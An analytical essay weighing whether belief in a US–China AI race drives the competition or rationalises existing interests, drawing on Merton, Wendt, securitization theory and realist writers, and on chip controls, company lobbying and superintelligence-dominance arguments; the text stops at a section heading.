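# Does belief in an AI race drive US–China competition, or does it justify interests that would drive it anyway?

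## What is the belief in an AI race, and what would it mean for it to drive the competition?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, American officials and technology executives have described the two countries as being in a race, often one that a single country could win for good, and have cited the race to defend a range of policies. Some observers think the belief in a race makes both governments compete more intensely than their circumstances require. Others think that two great powers, and the large companies inside them, would behave in much the same way without that belief, and that talk of a race mostly serves to justify what they want to do anyway.

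*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) shows why it is hard to tell from people's statements whether belief in a race drives the competition or justifies other interests. It opens with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its three signatories, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, predicted that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set world standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and they compared the task to winning the space race. On that basis, they proposed to remove regulations, steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, speed up permits for data centres, sell American AI abroad and enforce the limits on chip sales to China more tightly.

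Companies were already making the same argument. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, advised the White House on the coming plan. If Chinese developers could train their models on copyrighted work and American ones could not, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also cited competition with China when asking for protection from state AI laws, tax credits and loans, and faster government purchasing. In October OpenAI wrote again, warning of an "electron gap". It said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and urged Washington to aim for 100 a year and extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres. OpenAI's claims could all be true, but the policies it requested would also benefit the company. We therefore can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI was motivated by concern about the race or by its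 own need for electricity.

The competition involves much more than one strategy document. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Graylin, who has spent his career building technology businesses in both countries, reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American technology firms have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. Washington has also resisted regulation at home. After Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, the administration tried to use federal funding to get a similar effect, as Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security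 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, and Graylin reports that it has pushed some leading Chinese labs to adapt their models to domestic chips before release. A belief about AI might explain some of these actions and have little to do with others.

### Four claims in one word

Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, objects that the metaphor implies more than people notice. Someone who calls the competition a race may mean only that there is a contest, but the word also suggests that there is a finish line, that the rival is running for the same one, and that losing would be intolerable. People can, and do, believe some of these claims without the others.

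Hardly anyone denies the contest. Graylin, who thinks American strategy rests on a misdiagnosis, calls the competition with China real and the risks genuine.

The serious disagreement is over what counts as the finish line. It is usually taken to be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived. If those researchers are right, the finish line must be beyond AGI, since no country has yet come to dominate the others.

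Reaching such a level of AI would end the race only if it brought what the race's theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct how proponents expect this to happen. In this account, AI systems take over most AI research. Progress no longer depends on human researchers' abilities, and each better system speeds up the making of the next, so a small lead that would normally shrink grows instead. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stop them from trying again. Proponents assume that whoever builds superintelligence can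 also control it, which many researchers doubt.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter relies on the example of the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, because superintelligence would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade.

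Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whose 2025 letter Roggeveen quotes at length, accepts that the United States and China are competing over AI but doubts that the race has a finish line. He argues that Chinese labs are not years behind American ones, and that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. Graylin puts the gap between the best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Aschenbrenner argues that in a fast enough "intelligence explosion" even a lead of months could be decisive, and Wang allows an exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast a leader could convert better AI into usable power, compared with how fast a follower could catch up. The sceptics have some evidence that conversion is slow at present, as Graylin points out that clearing a model for classified American military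 use can take over 12 months. But a government that believed it held a war-winning technology might not wait for that clearance.

Someone who firmly believes the AI race has a finish line can still doubt that China is racing toward it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would follow "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had not yet done so. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They and Aschenbrenner read the facts similarly but give opposite advice. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to notice the same signs as Washington and wanted America to be well ahead by then. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race that has not properly begun.

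How bad it would be to lose depends on the rival as well as on the technology. Roggeveen argues that it would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany had built the nuclear bomb first, but that coming second, third or fourth during the Cold War made a less obvious difference. Aschenbrenner treats AI as closer to the wartime case, with "the free world's very survival" at stake. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" when the White House released the Action Plan. Someone who expected a long competition like the Cold War could accept every other part of the belief in a race and still see no case for emergency measures.

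In the strict sense, the race belief is that the United States and China are competing to reach a level of AI that would give whoever gets there first a lasting advantage. It assumes that the two countries are in a contest, that there is a finish line, and that both are heading for the same one. The conviction that losing would be intolerable makes the belief urgent. Much of the talk about a race commits the speaker to far less than this.

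### From philosophy to the White House

The strict version of the belief took about a decade to move from philosophy into government. Wang traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". American fears of losing an AI race to China arose separately. Transformer dates them to 2017, when China's State Council published its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Those early fears were mostly about familiar concerns such as military strength and commercial competition.

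According to Transformer, the two lines of thought met under President Biden. Concern about AGI was already part of the reasoning behind the chip controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT was released the following month, several ideas spread together through Washington policy circles: AGI was close, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer's author thinks the race story is overstated, but texts from 2024 support this part of the account. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared in June. Later that year Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay proposing an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep crucial chips from their rivals. The allies would then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for democratic reform; the alternative was to face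 a superior military. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope that the democracies could turn their lead into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

Someone could believe that winning an AI race would bring dominance and still oppose racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) took seriously the idea that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm all others, but concluded that rivals would never let it get that far. They expected rivals to sabotage any open bid for dominance, with measures ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dung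 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such deterrence slows both sides down. Yet two months before the strategy appeared, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible, since the strategy also urges states to strengthen their economies and militaries with AI. But they show that believing superintelligence could bring dominance leaves open much of what a state should do about it.

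The US government's definition of winning the AI race changed with the administration. Biden's officials had focused on keeping China from AGI. Under Trump, as Transformer reports, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, models and software. The introduction to the Action Plan does not mention AGI. Janet Egan, another of the CNAS commentators, described a move from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it, and AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) likewise interprets the plan as a bid for market share. The shift was incomplete, since the same plan calls for new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and officials disagreed among themselves about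 AGI. In its letter of March 2025, OpenAI combined both ideas of winning, announcing that America was approaching AGI and urging the government to make sure it was "winning diffusion".

In a contest for market share, a country that falls behind can recover. People who see the race this way may reply that standards are hard to displace once set, which would give the leader a lasting, though milder, advantage. Someone who thinks AGI will decide the whole competition wants to keep chips out of China, while someone focused on market share has a reason to sell them there. Officials kept using the word "race" while their approach to exports shifted, so the word alone cannot explain the policy. Any claim that belief in a race drives the competition therefore has to specify which version of the belief is involved.

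### What it means for a belief to drive conduct

The belief in an AI race drives the competition if actors with the same material interests would behave differently without it. An actor's material interests are what it stands to gain or lose in money, power or security, whatever it says or believes. The claim that the belief drives the competition is therefore about a situation that never occurred, in which the actors' interests are the same but the belief is absent.

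Asking what would happen without the belief in a race means supposing that officials believed something else about AI. A natural substitute is what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the expectation that AI will take over a large share of human work without giving any one state the power to prevail over all the others. If officials in Washington had held that view in 2022 or 2025, with the same chip industry, defence budget and quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan, they would still have wanted good AI for their armed forces and economy. They might still have restricted chips, perhaps later or less severely. A belief can therefore affect the timing and scale of a policy as well as whether it exists at all, and its effect can be large for chip controls and small for data centres.

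The belief could stand in any of three relations to interests and conduct:

- Independent cause: race belief → conduct, with material interests → conduct alongside it. The belief varies separately from the interests and changes what actors do.
- Mediator: material interests → race belief → conduct. The interests produce the belief and then work through it.
- By-product: material interests → conduct, and material interests → race belief, with no arrow from the belief to the conduct.

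Burglar alarms illustrate the difference. A family reads about break-ins in the next town, worries, and buys an alarm. Their worry is an independent cause. On another street, a salesman paid by commission goes door to door telling stories of burglaries, and the neighbours buy alarms out of fear. The fear led them to buy, but the commission gave the salesman a reason to frighten them, so the fear is a mediator. Another family buys an alarm because their insurer offers a discount that more than covers the price. Asked about it later, they mention burglaries, and by now they do worry a little. That worry is a by-product, because they would have bought the alarm without it.

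Without the fear, the alarms disappear in the first two stories but not in the last. We can therefore use the counterfactual test to identify a by-product, but not to distinguish an independent cause from a mediator, because both change what people do. To distinguish those, we have to ask where the belief came from and whether it would last without the interests behind it. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to reduce the fear. Good crime statistics might reassure the family that read the newspaper for years, but the salesman will keep giving his customers new reasons to be afraid.

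In real cases, belief and interest are mixed. A general may fear a Chinese breakthrough for reasons unrelated to profit, a contractor may repeat that fear because it helps sell software, and a senator who has listened to both may vote for the budget.

### Sincerity is a separate question

Whether people sincerely believe in the race is a separate question from whether that belief drives the competition, though the two are easily confused. The family with the insurance discount was sincerely worried, but its worry had no effect on what it did. The salesman persuaded people on the street to buy alarms, even though he may not have believed what he told them.

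In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that the company could match it. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". If the official was right, we would know the motive behind the claim but not its effect, which depended on whether the people who heard it believed it, and at least one of them came to disbelieve it. Wanting funding also wouldn't show that Altman was wrong or insincere, since someone who truly feared such a project would have asked for money too.

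An insincere claim can still influence policy if the people who hear it believe it, or fear looking weak to voters who do. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If that is even roughly accurate, the audience's belief matters, whether or not the speaker shares it.

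A sincere belief can also have no effect on a decision. Transformer is suspicious of the industry but grants that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns". One of them might work in an agency that would have restricted chip sales anyway, to keep China from using the chips for ordinary military computing. Private letters and memos could show that this official was sincere. But to find out whether the fear of losing a race changed the decision, we would need to compare the official with others who had the same interests without the fear, or with the same agency before the fear took hold.

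## How could a belief create the rivalry it describes?

People who see belief in an AI race as an independent cause of competition usually argue that it does more than prompt officials in Washington to act. They say that when a government prepares for a race, it can cause a rival that wasn't racing to start. This is the constructivist explanation, which holds that shared ideas about who is a rival and what is at stake help create the rivalry. Its central arguments come from sociology and international relations.

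### The rumour that ruins a bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the withdrawals ruin it and the rumour comes true. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the beginning, which Merton calls a "reign of error".

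Merton thought that two governments could help bring about a war by believing it was inevitable. Each would answer the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, and their stockpiles would grow.

The sociologist Michael Biggs later defined the idea more exactly in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). Under his definition, someone must believe something about another party, act on it, and by acting make it true. At least some of the people involved must also wrongly think that their belief reflected facts that already existed. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

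Biggs also replaced Merton's word "false" with "false or arbitrary". Suppose police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. Nobody can say for certain whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. But if it would have gone home had the police held back, their belief that it was violent was arbitrary, because the crowd would have acted differently if they had believed otherwise. China's intentions may have been similarly unsettled when American officials began to worry about them. There may be no fact about whether Beijing was "really" going to race, only about what it would have done under different treatment.

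Such facts are hard to establish, but in one of Merton's cases a change in union policy provided a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of the excluded workers were unemployed and took jobs at firms whose regular staff were on strike. When some unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from those industries, which showed that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking used to justify it.

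### How states learn to be enemies

Merton's depositors wanted to keep their savings both before and after the rumour. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that beliefs can also change what states want. His *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992) was a response to the realists, who hold that great powers compete because no authority above them can guarantee their safety. Wendt agreed that no such authority exists but argued that its absence explains little by itself. British missiles did not frighten Americans the way Soviet missiles did, and American power means something different to Canada than to Cuba. To predict which states will fear which others, we need to know how they regard each other as well as how they are armed.

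To explain how states come to regard each other as they do, Wendt imagined two states meeting for the first time. Both want to survive, and neither wants to conquer. One makes a move, such as advancing or laying down its weapons. The other guesses what the move means from how it looks and from what it would itself intend by such a move. It then responds, and the first state treats the response as evidence of the other's intentions. After many rounds, each has a settled view of the other and of its own position towards it. Wendt wrote that we would treat aliens as a threat if they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but would probably try to reassure them in return if they came in a single ship with what seemed to be a message of peace.

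Two states can become enemies this way without either wanting to. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Realists tend to see these dilemmas as inherent in relations between states. Wendt thought that states produce them through a history of threatening exchanges, but conceded that they are hard to undo once established. In a later book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, he distinguished systems in which states see each other as enemies, as rivals or as friends. The versions of the race belief fit this scale fairly well. People who believe the race is for market share see the other state as a rival, while those who believe the other state would use a decisive strategic advantage to disarm everyone else see it as an enemy.

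Wendt's argument makes the counterfactual test harder to apply, because the test removes the race belief but leaves the actors' material interests unchanged. In Wendt's view, states have no fixed "portfolio" of interests independent of their relationships. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory harms American security only if China is an adversary, and whether it is one depends partly on shared ideas. If he is right, the test assumes part of what it should explain. But the race belief is newer and narrower than the hostility between Washington and Beijing. We can take the quarrel over Taiwan and the general distrust as given, whatever their origins, and ask whether the belief in a race made the competition over AI worse.

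### From a claim to a budget and back

Wendt's imaginary states draw conclusions as if each were one person, but in a real government people have to persuade each other. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a theory of this persuasion in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They called it securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the subject, together with major policy documents, and concludes that securitization largely drives the story of an AI cold war. It distinguishes "cold war" and "arms race", which cast the other country as a threat to national security, from milder terms such as "AI competition".

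With securitization added, the process starts when someone with influence in Washington claims that China will dominate the world if it reaches AGI first. The claim has no effect unless its audience accepts it. As Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, a threat becomes a security matter only when the relevant people treat it as one, and measures that were hard to justify then begin to look necessary.

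Officials who accept the claim write it into strategies, budgets and the duties of particular offices. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the arms race idea as having grown from a "sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalised position" (quoted in He and Heeks). After that, even an official who privately doubts the claim has money to spend and rules to enforce, so the belief can keep having effects after the people who held it have left.

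American companies address their warnings to Washington, but Werner observes that Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders accepted that whoever falls behind in AI will be subjugated for good, they would have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up or, if they could not, to stop everyone else, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Werner's evidence that China has responded to American claims in this way is mixed, because the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 was its third round of such investment in a decade.

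Finally, people in Washington read China's response as proof that the race was real. Merton joked that we describe the same conduct differently depending on whose it is, as in "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is pigheaded." A government may see its subsidy for a chip factory as prudent, while its rival across the Pacific sees the same subsidy as a bid for dominance.

False beliefs about a rival have shaped policy in Washington before. In the Cold War's "bomber gap" and "missile gap", which He and Heeks recall, American officials made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength and later found that neither gap existed. These episodes don't show how much the Soviet Union did in response, and the constructivist explanation of the AI race also depends on the rival's response.

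### The argument applied to AI

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, made an early, cautious version of this argument. They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They suggested that the research community look for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

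This leaves open why China in particular should seem so threatening. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) examines the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". The title alludes to the "yellow peril", an old Western fear of East Asian peoples. Wendt's model suggests that such imagery could matter because it gives an audience a settled view of the other side before that side has acted. If it has this effect, American alarm should exceed what China's capabilities and conduct warrant. Americans also overestimated the Soviet Union, so such alarm does not require racial imagery, but the imagery could make an exaggerated threat easier to believe.

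Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the boldest version of the argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. In their account, each country reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more, and every round seems to confirm that the competition is real and urgent. They conclude that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. They infer this from international relations theory and do not point to any Chinese decision caused by American talk of a race.

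Arbel and Tokson have better evidence for another way racing strengthens a rival. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. This did not require anyone in Beijing to be afraid. However, DeepSeek would have learned just as much from o1 if OpenAI had built it purely for profit. The example suggests that fast American progress speeds up Chinese progress, but it doesn't show whether belief in a race caused the American progress.

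Merton's depositors believed their bank would fail, and by acting on that belief they made it fail. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about the security dilemma, only part of the belief in an AI race could fulfil itself in this way. If each government thinks the other is racing, both may end up racing. But believing that the first to reach superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage can't make it true, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. The two governments could therefore end up racing for a lasting advantage that neither can gain.

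Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a different prophecy that could fulfil itself without any response from China. They fear that the United States will lower its safety standards for military AI to stay ahead and end up weaker because the systems are unreliable.

### Does the argument hold?

The argument that the race belief created at least part of the rivalry depends on four premises:

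1. Without pressure from the United States, China would have raced less hard or not at all.
2. American officials accepted the race belief, and because of it did things that their material interests alone would not have led them to do.
3. Those actions made China compete harder.
4. Americans took China's response as evidence that the race had been real all along, and so continued.

The claim that China would otherwise have raced less is open to doubt, because the belief in a race may have been true from the start. The same doubt applies to Merton's own example, a bank run set in the Chicago banking panic of 1932. Biggs reports that economic historians who studied that panic found that the banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the sound ones. Runs did harm some healthy banks.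 In the panic of 1893, for example, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened looked no weaker than banks that never closed. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

If the AI competition resembles those panics, fear has changed its timing and severity, while the underlying conflict has determined most of the rest. The doubt applies more to some versions of the belief than to others. The United States can hardly have invented the contest, because China announced its ambition to lead in AI years before the United States restricted chip exports to China. The doubt is stronger for the belief that China is racing to superintelligence, since Rendall and colleagues could find no clear sign of such a race as late as 2026.

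A true belief can also affect events. A bank that is already insolvent may collapse this week instead of next year because its depositors panic. This isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because the depositors were right about the bank, but their panic still hastened the collapse. Similarly, showing that China was racing from the beginning would refute the charge that America created the race, but it wouldn't show that belief in the race had no effect on American policy.

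Critics say that ideas spread only where conditions favour them. Beeson, a political scientist, argues that constructivists underestimate the inherited structures that make some outcomes far more likely than others, especially where policymakers already think that one side's gain is the other's loss. On this view, a story about a Chinese AI threat would have got nowhere if Washington had been at ease with China. Biggs raises a related doubt about Merton's account of segregated schools, in which white officials said that they spent little on Black pupils because those pupils were less able. Biggs suspects that this belief was largely a rationalization for hatred and fear, so the officials might not have paid for equal schools even if they had thought the pupils equally able. Similarly, an official who cites the AI race when restricting chips might restrict them even without believing in a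 race.

Constructivists can reply that favourable conditions usually allow more than one idea. The Biden and Trump administrations both distrusted China but had different ideas of what winning the AI race meant. The reply is incomplete, because a new administration also brings new donors, advisers and commercial interests, which could explain the difference. But it does show that distrust of China alone did not determine what American officials believed about AI.

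The race belief also spreads more easily because people may act on it before it is proven. Biggs notes that people act on unproven beliefs when wrongly dismissing them would be far worse than wrongly accepting them, and when waiting is dangerous. A depositor loses little by withdrawing savings from a sound bank but loses everything by leaving them in a failing one. Someone who hears that the loser of the AI race will be dominated forever faces a similar choice, and may act even if they think the claim has only a small chance of being true. But racing is riskier than withdrawing savings, because it may provoke the other side and weaken safety. A listener who considered those risks would want better evidence before acting.

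American actions could have made China compete harder even if Chinese leaders do not share the race belief. In Biggs's account, a crowd fights back because the police have attacked it, whether or not it agrees with their opinion of it. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have reason to want Chinese ones even if nobody in Beijing has ever thought about superintelligence. But pressure may not produce more effort. Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true. According to Werner, advocates of racing probably expect a large American lead to bring China to the table to share the benefits. If they are right, acting on the race belief would end the race. The constructivist explanation requires them to be wrong about how China reacts, and theory alone cannot settle whether they are.

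Dale Copeland's objection is the most serious because it would explain the whole sequence without any story about a race. In a 2000 article quoted in E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’*, Copeland argued that Wendt had neglected uncertainty. States cannot be sure of each other's future intentions, and this "can be enough to lead security-seeking states to fight". If identities change, as Wendt emphasizes, the problem is worse, because a friendly government may give way to a hostile one for domestic reasons that diplomacy cannot control. Copeland's argument seems to fit AI well. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, as He and Heeks note, so a government cannot tell much about a rival's plans from its work on better models. Washington and Beijing could therefore fear each other's AI even if no one had told them they were in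 a race.

Wendt's 1992 article begins to answer this by arguing that people act on probabilities, which they estimate from what others have done. Attack is always possible, even between neighbours in a peaceful town, but people who acted only on the worst possibility could not live together. The United States likewise cannot be certain what Britain will want in 2050, but it doesn't plan for a British attack. A realist will say that Britain is too weak to worry about, and that a state should be more careful about an equal. Wendt concedes that a single predatory state can force the others into power politics, and that where there are only two states, the victim must defend itself or suffer the consequences.

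I think Copeland's point survives as an explanation of why the two governments are wary of each other's AI at all.

Uncertainty about a rival explains much less about how strongly and how soon officials react. If the rival might pull ahead gradually, they have reason to keep watch and keep up, but if it might gain permanent dominance within months, they have reason to act before they have the facts. Belief in a race adds this deadline. Officials who doubted the deadline could share all of Copeland's worries and still choose slower and milder policies.

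Some Americans who believe in the race do seem at risk of misreading China's response as proof of it. If they treat faster Chinese progress as evidence of a race and slower progress as evidence that the chip controls are working, no result could count against their belief. But a danger can be real even if people are wrong about how it arose. When a false rumour causes a bank to collapse, its depositors really do lose their money. Similarly, an official who became convinced that American policy had started the race would still have to deal with whatever chip industry and AI models China had built in response.

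## Would the two states compete as hard without the belief?

Copeland's argument about uncertainty belongs to a larger theory, which predicts that the United States and China would compete over AI even if nobody had called it a race. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that we can explain why great powers compete without knowing who leads them or what those leaders believe. They have to look after themselves because there is no world government to call on, a condition Waltz called anarchy. In this theory, states differ mainly in how much power they have. *Addressing the China Challenge*, a Los Angeles Review of Books assessment of realist writing on the two countries, compares states to billiard balls, which come in different colours but respond to a knock in similar ways.

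Anarchy affects how a state judges a bargain. Suppose the two countries could agree on a common standard for factory robots that would raise American output by 1 per cent and Chinese output by 2 per cent. Waltz thought that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?", because the one that gains more may later use the difference against the other. An American official with this concern for relative gains might reject the standard even though it would make Americans better off, and even if the official didn't expect robots to decide the rivalry.

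John Mearsheimer drew a gloomier conclusion from similar premises. According to the German broadcaster DW, his 2001 book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, argued that China would try to dominate Asia and that the United States would try to prevent it. His reasoning, in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (Mearsheimer, 2021), is that no state can be certain a well-armed rival won't attack, so the safest position is to be the strongest power in one's own region and to keep other great powers from dominating theirs. The United States reached that position around 1900 and then helped stop imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union from dominating their own regions. He thinks China is now copying the United States and would do so even if it were a democracy.

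In this account, China is America's rival because of its size. Mearsheimer estimated that in 2021 China had about 70 per cent of America's wealth and four times its population. The Soviet Union at its height had almost 60 per cent of America's wealth and only slightly more people. If Chinese income per head reached half the American level by 2050, China's economy would be 1.8 times the size of America's. Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues (2022) challenged much of this in *A Rival of America's Making?*, a debate over Mearsheimer's article. Andrew Nathan, a specialist on China, thought that an ageing population would keep Chinese income per head below even half the American level. Mearsheimer replied that Beijing would turn to automation to replace its missing workers. If so, China has a strong reason, unrelated to superintelligence, to want AI.

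### Why AI would be contested anyway

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) considered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks such as recognising images, and not superintelligence. He still expected AI to matter a great deal to the balance of power. He compared it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, because it has uses almost everywhere. It can steer drones, sort intelligence and help commanders coordinate a battle. It can also make an economy more productive, and a country needs wealth to stay militarily superior for long. A state that neglected AI could therefore fall behind both economically and militarily.

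States can lose ground by failing to use a new technology well, even when nobody gains a decisive advantage. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was devoted to its battleships and at first used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz warned that the United States could make Britain's mistake with AI. He also thought that if commercial companies led AI development, military uses would probably spread quickly and early leads would shrink, as in the competition over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. That would make permanent dominance less likely, but each country would still have good reason to keep up.

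Since then, armies have started using AI on a large scale. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that Maven, an American targeting system, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In an earlier test, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Späth believes that the contest between the United States and China goes to whoever comes first, but a general who had never heard that claim would still want a system that let 20 people do the work of 2,000, and would not want China to have a better one.

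Countries with no hope of dominating others also want military AI. Horowitz lists projects in Singapore, South Korea and Israel. He also notes that France, which almost certainly did not expect AI to let it overpower China, called AI critical to keeping its "operational superiority" in a 2017 defence review.

More recent writers start from the same premises. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously and propose mutual sabotage, begin with the realist point that states without a protector guard their relative power. They add that automated labour could become the main source of economic competitiveness. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the two governments are investing because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) applies a related theory,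 which holds that the danger comes when a rising state approaches the strength of the leading one. The theory traces national power to population, wealth and political capacity, and the paper argues that AI could change how fast each grows.

Realists can explain the competition even if it has no finish line, because a state worried about its relative position only needs to know whether it is falling behind. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like, which would be strange if they were competing for a known prize. Governments may also want to lead for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Barnhart on prestige in the space race and its possible parallels with AI.

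### The rivalry is older than talk of AGI

The order of events gives realists some of their best evidence. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014. A year later it published Made in China 2025, a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology in ten industries. It also spent the past decade developing what it calls military-civil fusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes this as a comprehensive plan to get technologies such as AI to the Chinese military faster.

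Mearsheimer dates the change in American policy to 2017, when the White House announced in a strategy document that great-power competition had returned. The Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. In May 2019 it barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign chipmakers that used American tools. Joe Biden had supported engagement with China as a senator and vice-president, but as president he promised "extreme competition". All this happened before ChatGPT appeared and before many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close.

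The belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest therefore can't have started the wider rivalry. Looser versions of the race belief are harder to rule out by date. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to build a "first mover advantage", and that September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Horowitz thought the remark reflected a spreading belief. Some officials may already have held that belief when the tariffs began. But the case against Huawei did not depend on it, since the House Intelligence Committee had warned American companies against Huawei's equipment in 2012, largely for fear of spying.

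Belief in an AI race could also have intensified a rivalry that began for other reasons. The tariffs and the Huawei restrictions are evidence that Washington would probably have restricted some Chinese technology without that belief. They are much weaker evidence that it would have imposed the countrywide chip controls of October 2022, which came after concern about AGI had reached some officials.

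### Telecoms, batteries and ships

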